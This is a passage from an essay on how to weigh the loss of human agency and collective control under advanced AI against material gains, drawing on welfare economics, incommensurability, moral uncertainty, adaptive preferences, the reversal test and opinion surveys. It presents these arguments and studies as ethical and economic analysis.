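Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying now. When he makes later years count for less, waiting becomes more attractive. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach the required capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment to make the AI safer, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the actual system.

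Bostrom's timing model probably overstates the harm of a short pause. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.75%, or 62 million people, because most people are decades from dying. If launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, a year's delay is worth it at Bostrom's death rate only if it lowers that risk by more than about two percentage points. At the actual rate, a reduction of just over 0.6 points is enough. A year of safety research could plausibly achieve that, although a year's delay that achieved nothing would still lose tens of millions of lives.

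The model also leaves a lot out. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, so human extinction counts for no more than their deaths. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people also want things that sums of life-years miss, such as living in a world they understand. Häggström, who is 58 and afraid that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

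Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. A mother whose child has malaria would give up traditions like the village choir for a cure, and perhaps her vote as well. On this view, comfortable people who write about such losses underrate how much others would gladly give up to be healthy and fed.

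Bostrom has some evidence that outsiders misjudge such choices. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who might have to decide for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep that time. But the study was about trading time for health, so it doesn't show what poor people would trade for income. Some poor people spend a lot on culture and company. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo found that the typical very poor household they studied in Udaipur, India, spent about a tenth of its yearly budget on festivals.

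The objection is still strong against slowing AI down just to protect crafts or satisfying jobs in rich countries, but it is much weaker when the loss is collective control. The mother would exchange her vote for the cure only if she could be sure of getting it, and a government that needed neither her work nor her taxes would have little reason to provide it once she had given up her vote. Poor people have the most to gain from the medicine, and they may also most need a way to make the government provide it.

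## Can the losses and the gains be measured on one scale?

A mother who would give up her vote for a malaria cure is comparing two very different goods without a unit of measurement. A forecaster has to compare many more goods, for millions of strangers. If all of them could be measured on one scale, she could add up the gains and subtract the losses. Economists usually use money for this, and some now use people's ratings of their own lives. Many philosophers doubt that any single scale would work.

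### Putting a price on the losses

Suppose a developer wants to buy the hall where a village choir sings. An economist could ask residents the most they would pay to keep it (their willingness to pay) and the least they would take to give it up (their willingness to accept). If residents could easily get another hall like it, the two amounts should be close.

People often want much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) pooled studies that had asked for both amounts. On average, the amount people wanted was about 3.3 times what they would pay, and about 6.2 times for environmental goods. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public ones, and hypothetical questions weren't the only cause.

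If 100 residents would each pay $50 to keep the hall, their total willingness to pay is $5,000. At the average ratio, their willingness to accept, the amount they would want in return for giving it up, is about $16,500. If the developer values the hall at $10,000, selling it looks worthwhile by the first measure but not by the second. The right measure depends on whose hall it is, because willingness to accept fits people who have a right to something and stand to lose it. In most forecasts of advanced AI, people lose control or skills they now have, so willingness to accept seems the better measure. But a girl born in 2045, after the handover, would never have had a vote, and an economist might ask only what she would pay for one.

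Willingness to pay is easier to measure than willingness to accept, but multiplying it by three or six is unlikely to give a good estimate of what people would demand. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) offered 4,000 American adults lotteries with real money at stake and found that the two amounts were at best weakly correlated. Someone who would pay a lot for a lottery ticket wasn't much more likely than anyone else to demand a lot for it. Votes and choirs differ from lottery tickets, but if the two amounts are barely related even for something this simple, no single multiplier is likely to work for harder cases.

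The amount people would pay to keep something and the amount they would accept to give it up both depend on their wealth. A farmer who lives on $1,000 a year can't pay $2,000 to keep his say over the village well, however much it matters to him. He could demand any sum for giving it up, but he might settle for $500 because that would change his life. A millionaire with the same attachment to the well would want far more.

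Economists can correct for this by giving extra weight to poor people's dollars. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, an article on the economics of climate change, point out that such weights were popular from the 1970s to the 1990s but most analysts now leave them out. If utility follows the logarithm of income, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. A forecaster who adds up unweighted dollars treats a dollar as worth the same to both people.

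There is still a case for putting prices on goods such as culture and relationships, because officials have to set budgets. *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024) warns that people often treat a good with no money value as having no value at all. Giving a choir hall a rough price may therefore protect it better than calling it priceless.

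### Counting points of life satisfaction

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with using wealth as a measure by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. A one-point change in one person's score for one year is a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. In 2021 the British Treasury published guidance that values a WELLBY at about £13,000.

If a new treatment raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 patients by half a point for two years, the gain is 1,000 WELLBYs. If closing a choir lowers the life satisfaction of 200 singers by a tenth of a point for five years, the loss is 100 WELLBYs. A point counts the same whether the person is rich or poor, and nobody has to put a price on singing.

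Life satisfaction scores can miss what people lack, because people get used to their circumstances. The residents of a town that an AI runs might rate their lives 9 out of 10, and someone who has never had a close friend may not miss having one. The scores therefore leave out any value that autonomy, friendship or a dying language has beyond its effect on people's satisfaction.

Life satisfaction surveys might still capture some of the value of political control. In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that people in Swiss cantons with more direct democracy were more satisfied with their lives. The difference was larger for citizens than for foreigners, who couldn't vote, so having a say seemed to matter as well as getting better policies. David Dorn and colleagues later controlled for more of the cultural differences between cantons and found no robust link. Even if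 the effect were real, surveys would probably miss it because it is small, although it would be enormous in total across billions of people.

The scale also stops at 10, so a woman who rates her life at 8 can gain at most two points, whether AI cures her backache or lets her live in good health to 150 (though the extra years would add WELLBYs of their own). People may also change what they mean by the numbers. If people in 2045 give a 7 to a life their grandparents would have called a 9, average scores could stay flat even if living conditions improved more than ever before.

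### When neither option is better

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, so it is natural to think they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out an argument against this, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. With an invented sum of money, it goes like this:

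1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 a year is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 still isn't better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers had been equally good, the extra $1,000 would have made the legal one better.
5. So the original careers aren't equally good, and neither is better than the other.

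Raz calls two careers incommensurable when neither is better than the other and a slight improvement to one doesn't make it better. Two equally heavy bags on a balance are different, because adding a coin to either one tips it. Living on $50,000 a year in a country whose citizens govern it and living on $60,000 in one governed by an AI could also be incommensurable. If you can't say which is better, raising the second figure to $60,100 probably won't help.

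Some philosophers reply that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are. Similarly, "better" may have borderline cases, and steps 1 and 3 may be neither true nor false.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the conclusion but denies that it makes the options impossible to compare. She thinks two things can be better, worse, equal or "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, so we can compare those two. If we imagine the sculptor improving in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, Chang thinks no single step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart if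 he was comparable just before it. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative. The claim about small steps is the weak point, because similar reasoning would show that a man who loses his hairs one at a time never becomes bald.

Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* treats incomparability as a more serious problem for practical reason than incommensurability. If two futures were incomparable, then in her view no comparison could justify choosing either. If they are on a par, people may reasonably choose either, and a large enough improvement to one could still make it better than the other. An extra $100 wouldn't settle the choice between self-government and government by an AI, but a cure for every childhood disease might. A forecaster could therefore use a range of exchange rates. Suppose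 reasonable people value a say in government at anywhere between $5,000 and $40,000 a year. Then $3,000 a year is too little to make up for losing it, $100,000 is enough, and for $20,000 no single answer is correct.

A series of reasonable choices can also leave people worse off. Suppose citizens hand their government to an AI, and income rises from $50,000 to $60,000. Some years later they take back control of everything except the police, and income falls to $49,000. If each choice was between options on a par, each was defensible, but the citizens end up with less control and less money than they started with. Broome answers that nobody can sensibly endorse both choices, so anyone who makes the second has to disown the first. That may be enough for one person choosing a career, but it helps a country less, because different governments may make the two decisions and nobody has to endorse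 both.

### Prices people refuse to name

Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their husband or wife for a month. Raz thinks part of the reason is that refusing to weigh a marriage against money is a condition of having that kind of relationship. In his view, someone who prefers money makes no mistake, but has chosen a life without that kind of companionship. He therefore doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money. Chang objects that this account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

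If Raz is right, asking Ruth how much money she would take to stop having lunch with Ana won't tell you what their friendship is worth. She might name a price for missing one lunch, but if she would sell the friendship, she probably doesn't have the kind of friendship you meant to measure.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how people react when others make such trade-offs. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a small boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him for choosing the other needs, and they thought less of him if he hesitated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. In another version, he had one liver and two sick boys, and people thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls a choice between a life and money "taboo"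 and a choice between two lives "tragic".

These findings show which comparisons people consider decent, but they don't show that comparison is impossible. The hospital's other needs presumably include other patients, so the administrator may have faced a tragic choice that the story described as a taboo one. Similarly, with AI, trading votes for a bigger dividend sounds corrupt, but trading them for malaria drugs sounds like a terrible dilemma. A forecaster can reduce this effect by saying what the money would buy.

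Tetlock's work also gives a reason to distrust surveys of willingness to pay. Some people answer zero, or don't answer, because they object to the question. If analysts treat those zeros as real valuations, they count people who may care most about a good as though they didn't care at all. If they leave those people out, the average may still be too low.

### Thresholds and absolute priority

We could give agency absolute priority over material goods instead of looking for an exchange rate between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the philosopher James Griffin's terms, one value trumps another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. If agency trumps wealth, no gain in wealth can make up for losing even a little agency.

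Hardly anyone accepts this across the board, since people sign employment contracts and obey speed limits. Griffin also describes a weaker view, on which one value outranks another only once people have enough of something. John Rawls's theory of justice works roughly like this. Once a society is rich enough for people to make real use of their basic liberties, it must not trade those liberties for more wealth. Nussbaum's minimum level of each capability is another threshold. On such views, a starving country might reasonably put food ahead of votes, but a country on $25,000 a head couldn't justify trading its votes for $1.6 million.

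Thresholds fit many people's judgements, but it is hard to say where to put them. Suppose citizens must be able to replace their government at least every five years. Some benefits could then justify lengthening the time between elections from four years to five, but no benefit could justify adding one more day.

Risk is a more serious problem for absolute priority. Suppose an AI system could cure cancer, which kills about ten million people a year, but using it raised the chance of permanently losing human control by one in a billion. If control has absolute priority, people should refuse the cure. Material benefits could count only when two policies carried exactly the same risk to control, which practically never happens. A threshold view has the same problem whenever a policy slightly raises the chance that someone will fall below the minimum.

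One response is to ignore very small risks, say those below one in a million. But if a country makes 10,000 decisions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, the total risk is about 1%. Someone could also hide a large risk by splitting one decision into many small ones.

A very large but finite weight works better. Suppose a permanent loss of control is 1,000 times as bad as a year of cancer deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance of it is then as bad as about ten deaths, so people should take the cure. If the chance is one in a thousand, it is as bad as a year of cancer deaths, and people should consider carefully whether to take the cure. Absolute priority is easier to defend as a limit on what people may do to each other. For example, someone can accept a rule that no government may buy its citizens' votes without treating every tiny risk to voting as a disaster, because the rule forbids a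 particular act.

### A worked example

We can see how much depends on the exchange rate by working through one simple formula. Let M stand for material goods and A for agency, and let both start at 1. Their combined value is

V = [½M^ρ + ½A^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily more of one good makes up for less of the other, which economists call substitutability. At ρ = 1 the goods are perfect substitutes, and they become harder to substitute as ρ falls. V also starts at 1. If V rises to 4, the new situation is as good as having four times as much of both goods.

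Now suppose M rises to 64, as the dividend does in Plan A, and A falls to 0.25. The value for A is invented, and using it means assuming that someone has found a way to measure agency.

- If ρ = 1, V is the ordinary average, ½ × 64 + ½ × 0.25, or about 32.
- As ρ approaches 0, V approaches the square root of M × A, which is √16, or 4.
- If ρ = −1, V is 1 ÷ (½ × 1/64 + ½ × 1/0.25), or about 0.5.

So the same forecasts of income and agency can make the future 32 times as good as the present, four times as good, or half as good, depending on ρ. V falls below 1 when ρ is below about −0.44. At ρ = −1, even infinite income couldn't raise V above 0.5 while A stayed at 0.25.

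The value of extra agency, measured in material goods, also changes. At the start, a small gain in agency is worth an equal gain in material goods, whatever ρ is. In the later situation, with ρ near 0, raising A from 0.25 to 0.26 increases V as much as raising M from 64 to 66.56, so a small gain in agency is worth a gain in material goods 256 times as large.

The table gives other cases. The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), is the measure that economists usually report.

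| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | V when M = 64 and A = 0.25 | Material goods worth as much as one unit of agency, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 32 | 1 |
| 0.41 | 1.7 | 15 | 26 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 4 | 256 |
| −0.44 | 0.69 | 1 | About 2,900 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 65,500 |

The weight on agency and the unit for M matter as much as ρ, and someone could choose them to get a particular answer without changing any forecast. The formula gives agency half the weight. With a weight of 10%, V at ρ = −1 is about 2.4, a gain instead of a halving. Going by the surveys of income and mood, a 64-fold rise in dollars might raise average happiness by only about a tenth. If M measures happiness and rises from 1 to 1.1, V is below 0.7 even at ρ = 1, and the future is worse than the present in every row.

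### Why scarce goods gain value

Environmental economists use almost the same formula, with forests or clean air in place of agency, to estimate how much people will value nature in a century if incomes keep growing and nature doesn't. Sterner and Persson illustrate this with servants. One or two centuries ago, perhaps 5% of people employed maids. Incomes have risen enormously since then, but the share of people with maids hasn't, because maids' wages rose about as fast as everyone else's income.

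In the same way, richer people want more television shows and more trips to national parks, as Drupp and colleagues observe. Companies respond by making more shows, but nobody makes more wilderness, so what people would pay for wilderness goes up. The proposed rule for officials is that this amount rises each year by

ξ × (growth of market goods − growth of the scarce good)

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1%. In the formula for V, it equals 1 − ρ. If ξ is 1, incomes grow by 2% a year and a forest stays the same size, people's willingness to pay for the forest also grows by 2% a year. Over a century, with future benefits discounted at 2% a year, that makes the forest worth 131% more today than if officials had kept its yearly value fixed.

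Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, estimated ξ from 396 studies in 74 countries. Their central estimate was 0.59, which corresponds to ρ = 0.41. If agency were like the average benefit from nature, V in the worked example would be about 15. Their estimate for the spiritual and religious value of nature, which seems closer to a cultural practice, was 0.87. That would lower V to about 6.5, but the 0.87 is based on only 57 observations and could easily be off by 0.3 or more.

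These figures shouldn't reassure anyone much. The studies compared people on different incomes today, few of whom were nearly 64 times as rich as the others. They measured willingness to pay, which tends to be lower than willingness to accept compensation. Where a study asked about several sizes of change, the researchers used the smallest. The value people place on slightly cleaner air is poor evidence of how they would value losing three-quarters of their control over their lives.

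Sterner and Persson also expect substitution to get much harder as a vital good runs short. A 1% loss of farm output would be a nuisance, but a 50% loss would make food so expensive that people would have little left to spend on anything else. They add that averages mislead when some goods are easier to replace than others, because the hardest to replace come to dominate the total. Agency probably works the same way. A higher income easily makes up for letting an AI choose your restaurants, but it is much less clear what would make up for being unable to remove your government.

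In a well-known model of climate policy, Sterner and Persson assumed that people get 10% of their utility from the environment and set the elasticity at 0.5 (ρ = −1). The best policy then kept carbon dioxide at about 450 parts per million in 2100, compared with over 600 when they ignored rising scarcity. With an elasticity of 1, the difference almost disappeared. In the worked example, a unit of agency becomes 256 times as valuable at that elasticity, but the quantity of agency relative to material goods falls by the same factor, so agency's share of the total value doesn't change. Its share grows only when the elasticity is below 1.

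The analogy fits political influence better than individual agency. Better medicine and more free time can increase individual agency, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that all agency gets scarcer as incomes rise.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Nobody knows the correct value of ρ, and no experiment will settle whether autonomy is good in itself. People still have to decide, so philosophers have proposed ways to act without knowing which moral view is right, a situation called moral uncertainty.

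The simplest proposal is to act on the moral view you think most likely. If you are 51% sure that only pleasure matters, you ignore everything else, however much is at stake on the other views. William MacAskill and Toby Ord are among those who prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which applies the method people use for bets to moral views. For each option, you multiply its choiceworthiness under each view by how likely you think that view is, then add up the results.

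Averaging across moral views is difficult because they don't share a unit. Suppose you are sure that ρ is either 1 or −1, and must choose between the present and the future in the worked example. If you average V itself, you should accept the new future if you think there is at least a 1.6% chance that ρ = 1, because the possible gain is 31 and the possible loss is only 0.5. That threshold rises to 17% if you average the logarithm of V, and to 51% if you average −1/V. All three methods rank the futures identically once you know ρ. They differ only in how they compare the stakes under the two views, and neither view implies a particular way to do that.

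Absolute priority causes even more trouble here. If you think there is a 1% chance that agency has infinite weight, 1% of infinity is still infinite, so all your decisions depend on a view you think is almost certainly wrong. You could prevent this by rescaling every view so that the difference in value between its best and worst options is the same. But with only two options, this means choosing the one you think is more likely to be right, and the size of the stakes again makes no difference.

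Nick Bostrom has suggested imagining a moral parliament instead. Each view gets seats in proportion to how likely you think it is, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. If 60 delegates hold that ρ = 1 and 40 hold that ρ = −1, the 60 win any ordinary vote. Bostrom therefore proposes that the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, with each side's chance equal to its share of the votes. If they fail to agree, the 60 expect an average V of about 19.7, calculated with ρ = 1, and the 40 expect about 0.7, calculated with ρ = −1.

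Now somebody proposes a slower plan, in which M rises to 48 and A falls only to 0.5. The majority calculates V as 24, and the minority calculates it as 0.99. Both sides prefer this to the lottery, and no delegate has had to compare the stakes on one view with the stakes on another. In return for the minority's consent, people keep twice as much agency and give up a quarter of the material goods.

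The parliament can find such a compromise only if someone thinks of it and it is technically possible. Both sides may also prefer several deals to the lottery, with no agreed rule for choosing among them. The result can depend on how you divide the views as well, since ten versions of hedonism might bargain differently from one. The main problem is that someone has to assign the seats. A forecaster who gives perfect substitution 60 seats and a colleague who gives it 20 could agree on every predicted fact, run the parliament correctly, and still recommend different futures.

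## Whose values should decide what counts as a loss?

The delegates in Bostrom's moral parliament represent views that people hold today, but most people who would live under AI in the long run haven't been born. Suppose Mira is born in 2045 in the town where an AI runs the council. At thirty she is healthy, spends her evenings with artificial companions, and rates her life 9 out of 10. She has never voted, and choosing a council by a show of hands seems as odd to her as choosing a surgeon that way. Her grandmother, who voted for forty years and sang in the choir, thinks Mira is missing a great deal. A forecaster who says the town would be better or worse than it is today has to judge it by somebody's values.

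### When people don't miss what they lack

The simplest reason to use Mira's values is that she has to live in the world being forecast. The past also gives us reason to distrust her grandmother's judgment. A forecaster in 1900 would probably have counted women becoming lawyers as a loss to family life, and the decline of churchgoing as a disaster. Most people today wouldn't accept that judgment of their own lives, so they need a good reason to judge Mira's life in a similar way.

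One possible reason is that Mira's preferences are adaptive, like those of a monk who grew up in a monastery and knows no other life. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes his mind only because the grapes are out of reach, and does so without noticing, so his new opinion is a poor reason to keep grapes from him. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics did.

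Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thinks the widows had learned to expect very little, not that they were healthier. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them they were entitled to better. They then became much less content, so a satisfaction survey might have counted the programme as a harm.

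Outsiders can easily misuse this argument. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes points out that people have used it to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. Mira's grandmother has adapted too, for instance to working for a living and to the prospect of dying at about 85. If adaptation alone discredited a preference, hardly any preferences would be credible.

A more usable test is whether a person would keep her preference after giving the alternative a fair trial, and after learning how she came to have the preference, including who gains from it. If she would keep it in both cases, it deserves full weight however it began. If she would drop it in either case, the fact that she adapted to her circumstances discredits it. If she has never had the chance to find out, her contentment is weak evidence. Elster suggests something similar when he notes that people who stop wanting what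 they can't have tend to want it again once they can have it, whereas what they learn from experience stays with them.

Suppose 1,000 people who grew up in a town run by an AI spend two years in a neighbouring town that governs itself. Before they leave, 950 say they prefer to have the AI in charge, and afterwards 600 still do. Adaptation apparently explained much of the original majority, but the 600 have tried both systems, so we should take their preference seriously. Researchers should also send 1,000 people the other way. If 600 of them still prefer self-government afterwards, most people in both groups favour the town they grew up in, and their answers are little help in deciding which town is better.

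Such a trial is possible only if people can leave and have somewhere to go. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* treats a right of exit as the main safeguard in liberal visions of the future, but notes that it is unclear who could enforce it against far more capable AI systems. If every town had handed over its council, nobody could test Mira's preference. If she failed the test, her contentment couldn't settle the matter, but that wouldn't prove her grandmother right.

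### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

The grandmother had to vote on the handover before she knew what living with it would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't assess some choices in the usual way. She imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say it is wonderful, but that you can't understand until you try. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

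1. To choose rationally in the usual way, you compare what your life would be like for you under each option.
2. You can't know what some experiences are like until you have had them.
3. Some of these experiences also change what you care about.
4. So you can't make the comparison beforehand, and it is unclear whether your present or your future preferences should count.

Paul's real-life example is having a first child. You can't learn how you would feel about being changed in that way by asking parents or looking at their average happiness in surveys, because the parents have already changed. Paul suggests basing the choice partly on whether you want to discover who you would become.

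Curiosity may be a good enough reason for one person to become a parent, but it is a weak reason for a majority to make an irreversible choice for everyone else. A country also has less evidence than a would-be parent, because no country has handed its government to an AI before. However, even without knowing how the change would feel, the grandmother could find out a good deal about it, including whether residents could dismiss the AI and whether anyone would still teach the choir's songs. Paul's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for theories on which only experience matters than for someone who objects to living under a power she can't remove. Mira, who grew up in the town, never went through the change.

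### Would more human control than today be better?

The grandmother may think the present amount of human control is about right simply because she is used to it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a check for this sort of status quo bias. If someone thinks that reducing a quantity would make things worse, ask her whether increasing it would also make things worse. If she says yes, she believes that the present amount happens to be better than a little more or a little less. Very few amounts can have that property, so she needs to explain why today's is one of them. If she can't, we should suspect bias. (De Brigard's experiment with people who were already in an experience machine relies on a similar reversal.)

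Some of the evidence for status quo bias comes from Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one. Both groups could have been right only if their needs happened to match the service they already had.

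Banks already use software to decide on loans, and many countries let unelected officials set interest rates. Someone who thinks less human control would be worse should therefore say whether more control than we have today would be better. If she would like a person to review every refused loan, she passes this test, though she may still be mistaken. Many Americans seem to be in her position. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, found that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives and 17% were comfortable with the amount they had.

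The test counts more heavily against people who fear that curing ageing would make life meaningless. Bostrom and Ord cite an American presidential council on bioethics, which worried about much longer lives but said it wouldn't favour shorter ones either. They reply that the council needs to explain why the present maximum lifespan is best. Similarly, someone who says that a four-day working week would leave people without purpose should say whether six days would be better.

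An attachment to the present can pass the reversal test in several ways. The effort of changing may outweigh the benefit, as it might when a country considers switching to different units of measurement. Change may also be too risky. Suppose letting an AI make a decision has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 20. The expected result is a loss of 1.1, so the present arrangement is the better choice even if it isn't ideal. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of reasoning but point out that uncertainty alone doesn't favour keeping things as they are, since a change could also turn out better than expected.

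They also say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. If human control today is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, it would be surprising for 60 to be better than both 59 and 61, but it could easily be better than both 5 and 100, because the best amount might lie anywhere in between. The test is therefore a reasonable challenge to someone who objects to giving up a little more control, but a poor one to someone who objects to giving up nearly all of it.

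Some losses matter even though having more of the same kind of thing wouldn't be better. People speak roughly 7,000 languages. Someone who would mourn the loss of half of them needn't want linguists to invent another 3,500, because the new ones wouldn't have been passed down from anyone's ancestors. Cohen's bias towards keeping particular valuable things passes the test for the same reason. The grandmother's attachment to her choir also passes, but Mira doesn't share that attachment.

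Bostrom and Ord add a "double" version of the test, which can also be applied to control. Suppose forged videos make it harder for voters to judge their council, and the town adopts an AI fact-checker that restores their judgement to its old level. Years later the forgeries stop, and with the fact-checker still in place, voters judge the council better than they did before the forgeries began. Hardly anyone would scrap the fact-checker to return to the old level. If residents would keep it, they should have wanted it even without the forgeries. People who value collective control therefore have reason to welcome AI that strengthens it.

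### What people say now

Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans in June 2025 whether the increased use of AI in society would make people better or worse at four things. Most of the respondents not shown in the table weren't sure.

| Ability | Better | Worse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 16% | 53% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| Making difficult decisions | 19% | 40% | 20% |
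| Solving problems | 29% | 38% | 15% |

These answers are predictions, so they don't show how much people would mind. Other questions in the survey came closer to measuring values. 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. 60% wanted AI to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 27% wanted it to play at least a small one. 66% wanted it to play at least a small role in developing new medicines. Many Americans apparently want AI to help cure diseases but not to help govern. Kennedy and colleagues didn't ask which people would choose if they had to accept both or neither.

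People are less pessimistic about their own use of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 21% of American adults said chatbots helped their creativity and 11% said chatbots hurt it. For their relationships, 6% said chatbots helped, 7% said they hurt, and 35% saw no effect. About half of adults don't use chatbots or didn't answer. People may think that others are more easily harmed than they are. But both sets of answers could be right, since Doshi and Hauser found that AI could improve each writer's story while making the stories more alike.

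Young adults use AI most, but in the 2025 survey they worried more than older people about these losses. Among those under 30, 58% expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships, against 40% of those aged 65 and over. This may suggest that people don't quickly stop minding such losses. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. In Sweden, the share among adults under 35 rose from 24% to 45% in a single year. But all of these people remember life before chatbots, so we can't tell from them how Mira's generation would feel. In Project Liberty's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans*, the heaviest users were somewhat more hopeful than other Americans, though only 46% of daily users expected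 AI to make people better at solving problems. They may have learned something about AI, got used to it, or been hopeful to begin with.

Answers also depend on where people live. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) covers 36 countries, including the United States. In the median high-income country, 40% were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% in the median middle-income country. In both groups, only about one person in seven was mainly excited. The gap was wider on jobs, where 55% in high-income countries and 36% in middle-income ones expected AI to reduce employment over the next 20 years. These differences are only weak evidence that people with less money care more about the gains, because general concern was only loosely related to national income and 28% of people in middle-income countries had heard nothing at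 all about AI, against 9% in high-income ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic. A forecast that relied on American opinion would reflect the values of a country with about 4% of the world's population.

### Everyone who might ever live

None of these surveys includes anybody who will be born later. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who lives in it, so future people could easily outweigh those alive today. Suppose a handover to AI takes a tenth of a good life from each of eight billion living people. That is as bad as losing 800 million good lives. If the handover also raises the chance of a future with ten trillion good lives by one in 10,000, the expected gain of a billion good lives is larger than the loss.

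The same arithmetic can count against the handover. If the handover permanently took 1% of a good life from each of those ten trillion people, the loss would equal 100 billion lives, or 125 times what present people lose. On the total view, then, whether a loss of agency is permanent matters far more than how much it hurts the people who first go through it.

The total view also implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small one with wonderful lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level views avoid the original version by setting some positive level of well-being, then adding the amount by which each life exceeds it and subtracting the amount by which each life falls short.

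MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse take a similarly long view in a series of essays called *Better Futures*. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that the future would then be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as feasible if we avoid catastrophe would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe alongside extinction, so he isn't suggesting that people give up control in return for abundance.

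In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war is over and nature thrives. They think even this could fall far short, because it might be very small compared with what was possible, mistreat digital minds or rest on a mistaken idea of well-being. Its residents might never notice, and people might even engineer their children's preferences so that they were highly satisfied with mediocre lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill would therefore not be reassured by a rating like Mira's 9 out of 10.

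In one model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If autonomy is 0.1 and four other factors are 0.9, the average is 0.74 but the product is about 0.07. Since no factor can exceed 1, extra wealth can't make up for the missing autonomy. If all five factors vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected average is 0.5 but the expected product is about 0.03.

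These figures depend on an unusual way of measuring value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one future more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. If a pleasant, abundant future is worth 10% of the best, then an 11% chance of the best and an 89% chance of extinction is better than the pleasant future for certain. Few people alive today would accept that gamble. MacAskill replies that he doesn't think people should always maximise the good, and that special obligations to present people count too. The measure also requires every pair of futures to be comparable, which rules out Chang's view that some are on a par.

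In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future as barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value. Our own world without its suffering might be such a future. For now, MacAskill would avoid choosing anyone's final values and aim for "viatopia", his term for a society with very low risks of catastrophe, many moral views and many futures still open to it. That would suit the grandmother better than a permanent handover.

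### AI systems as heirs

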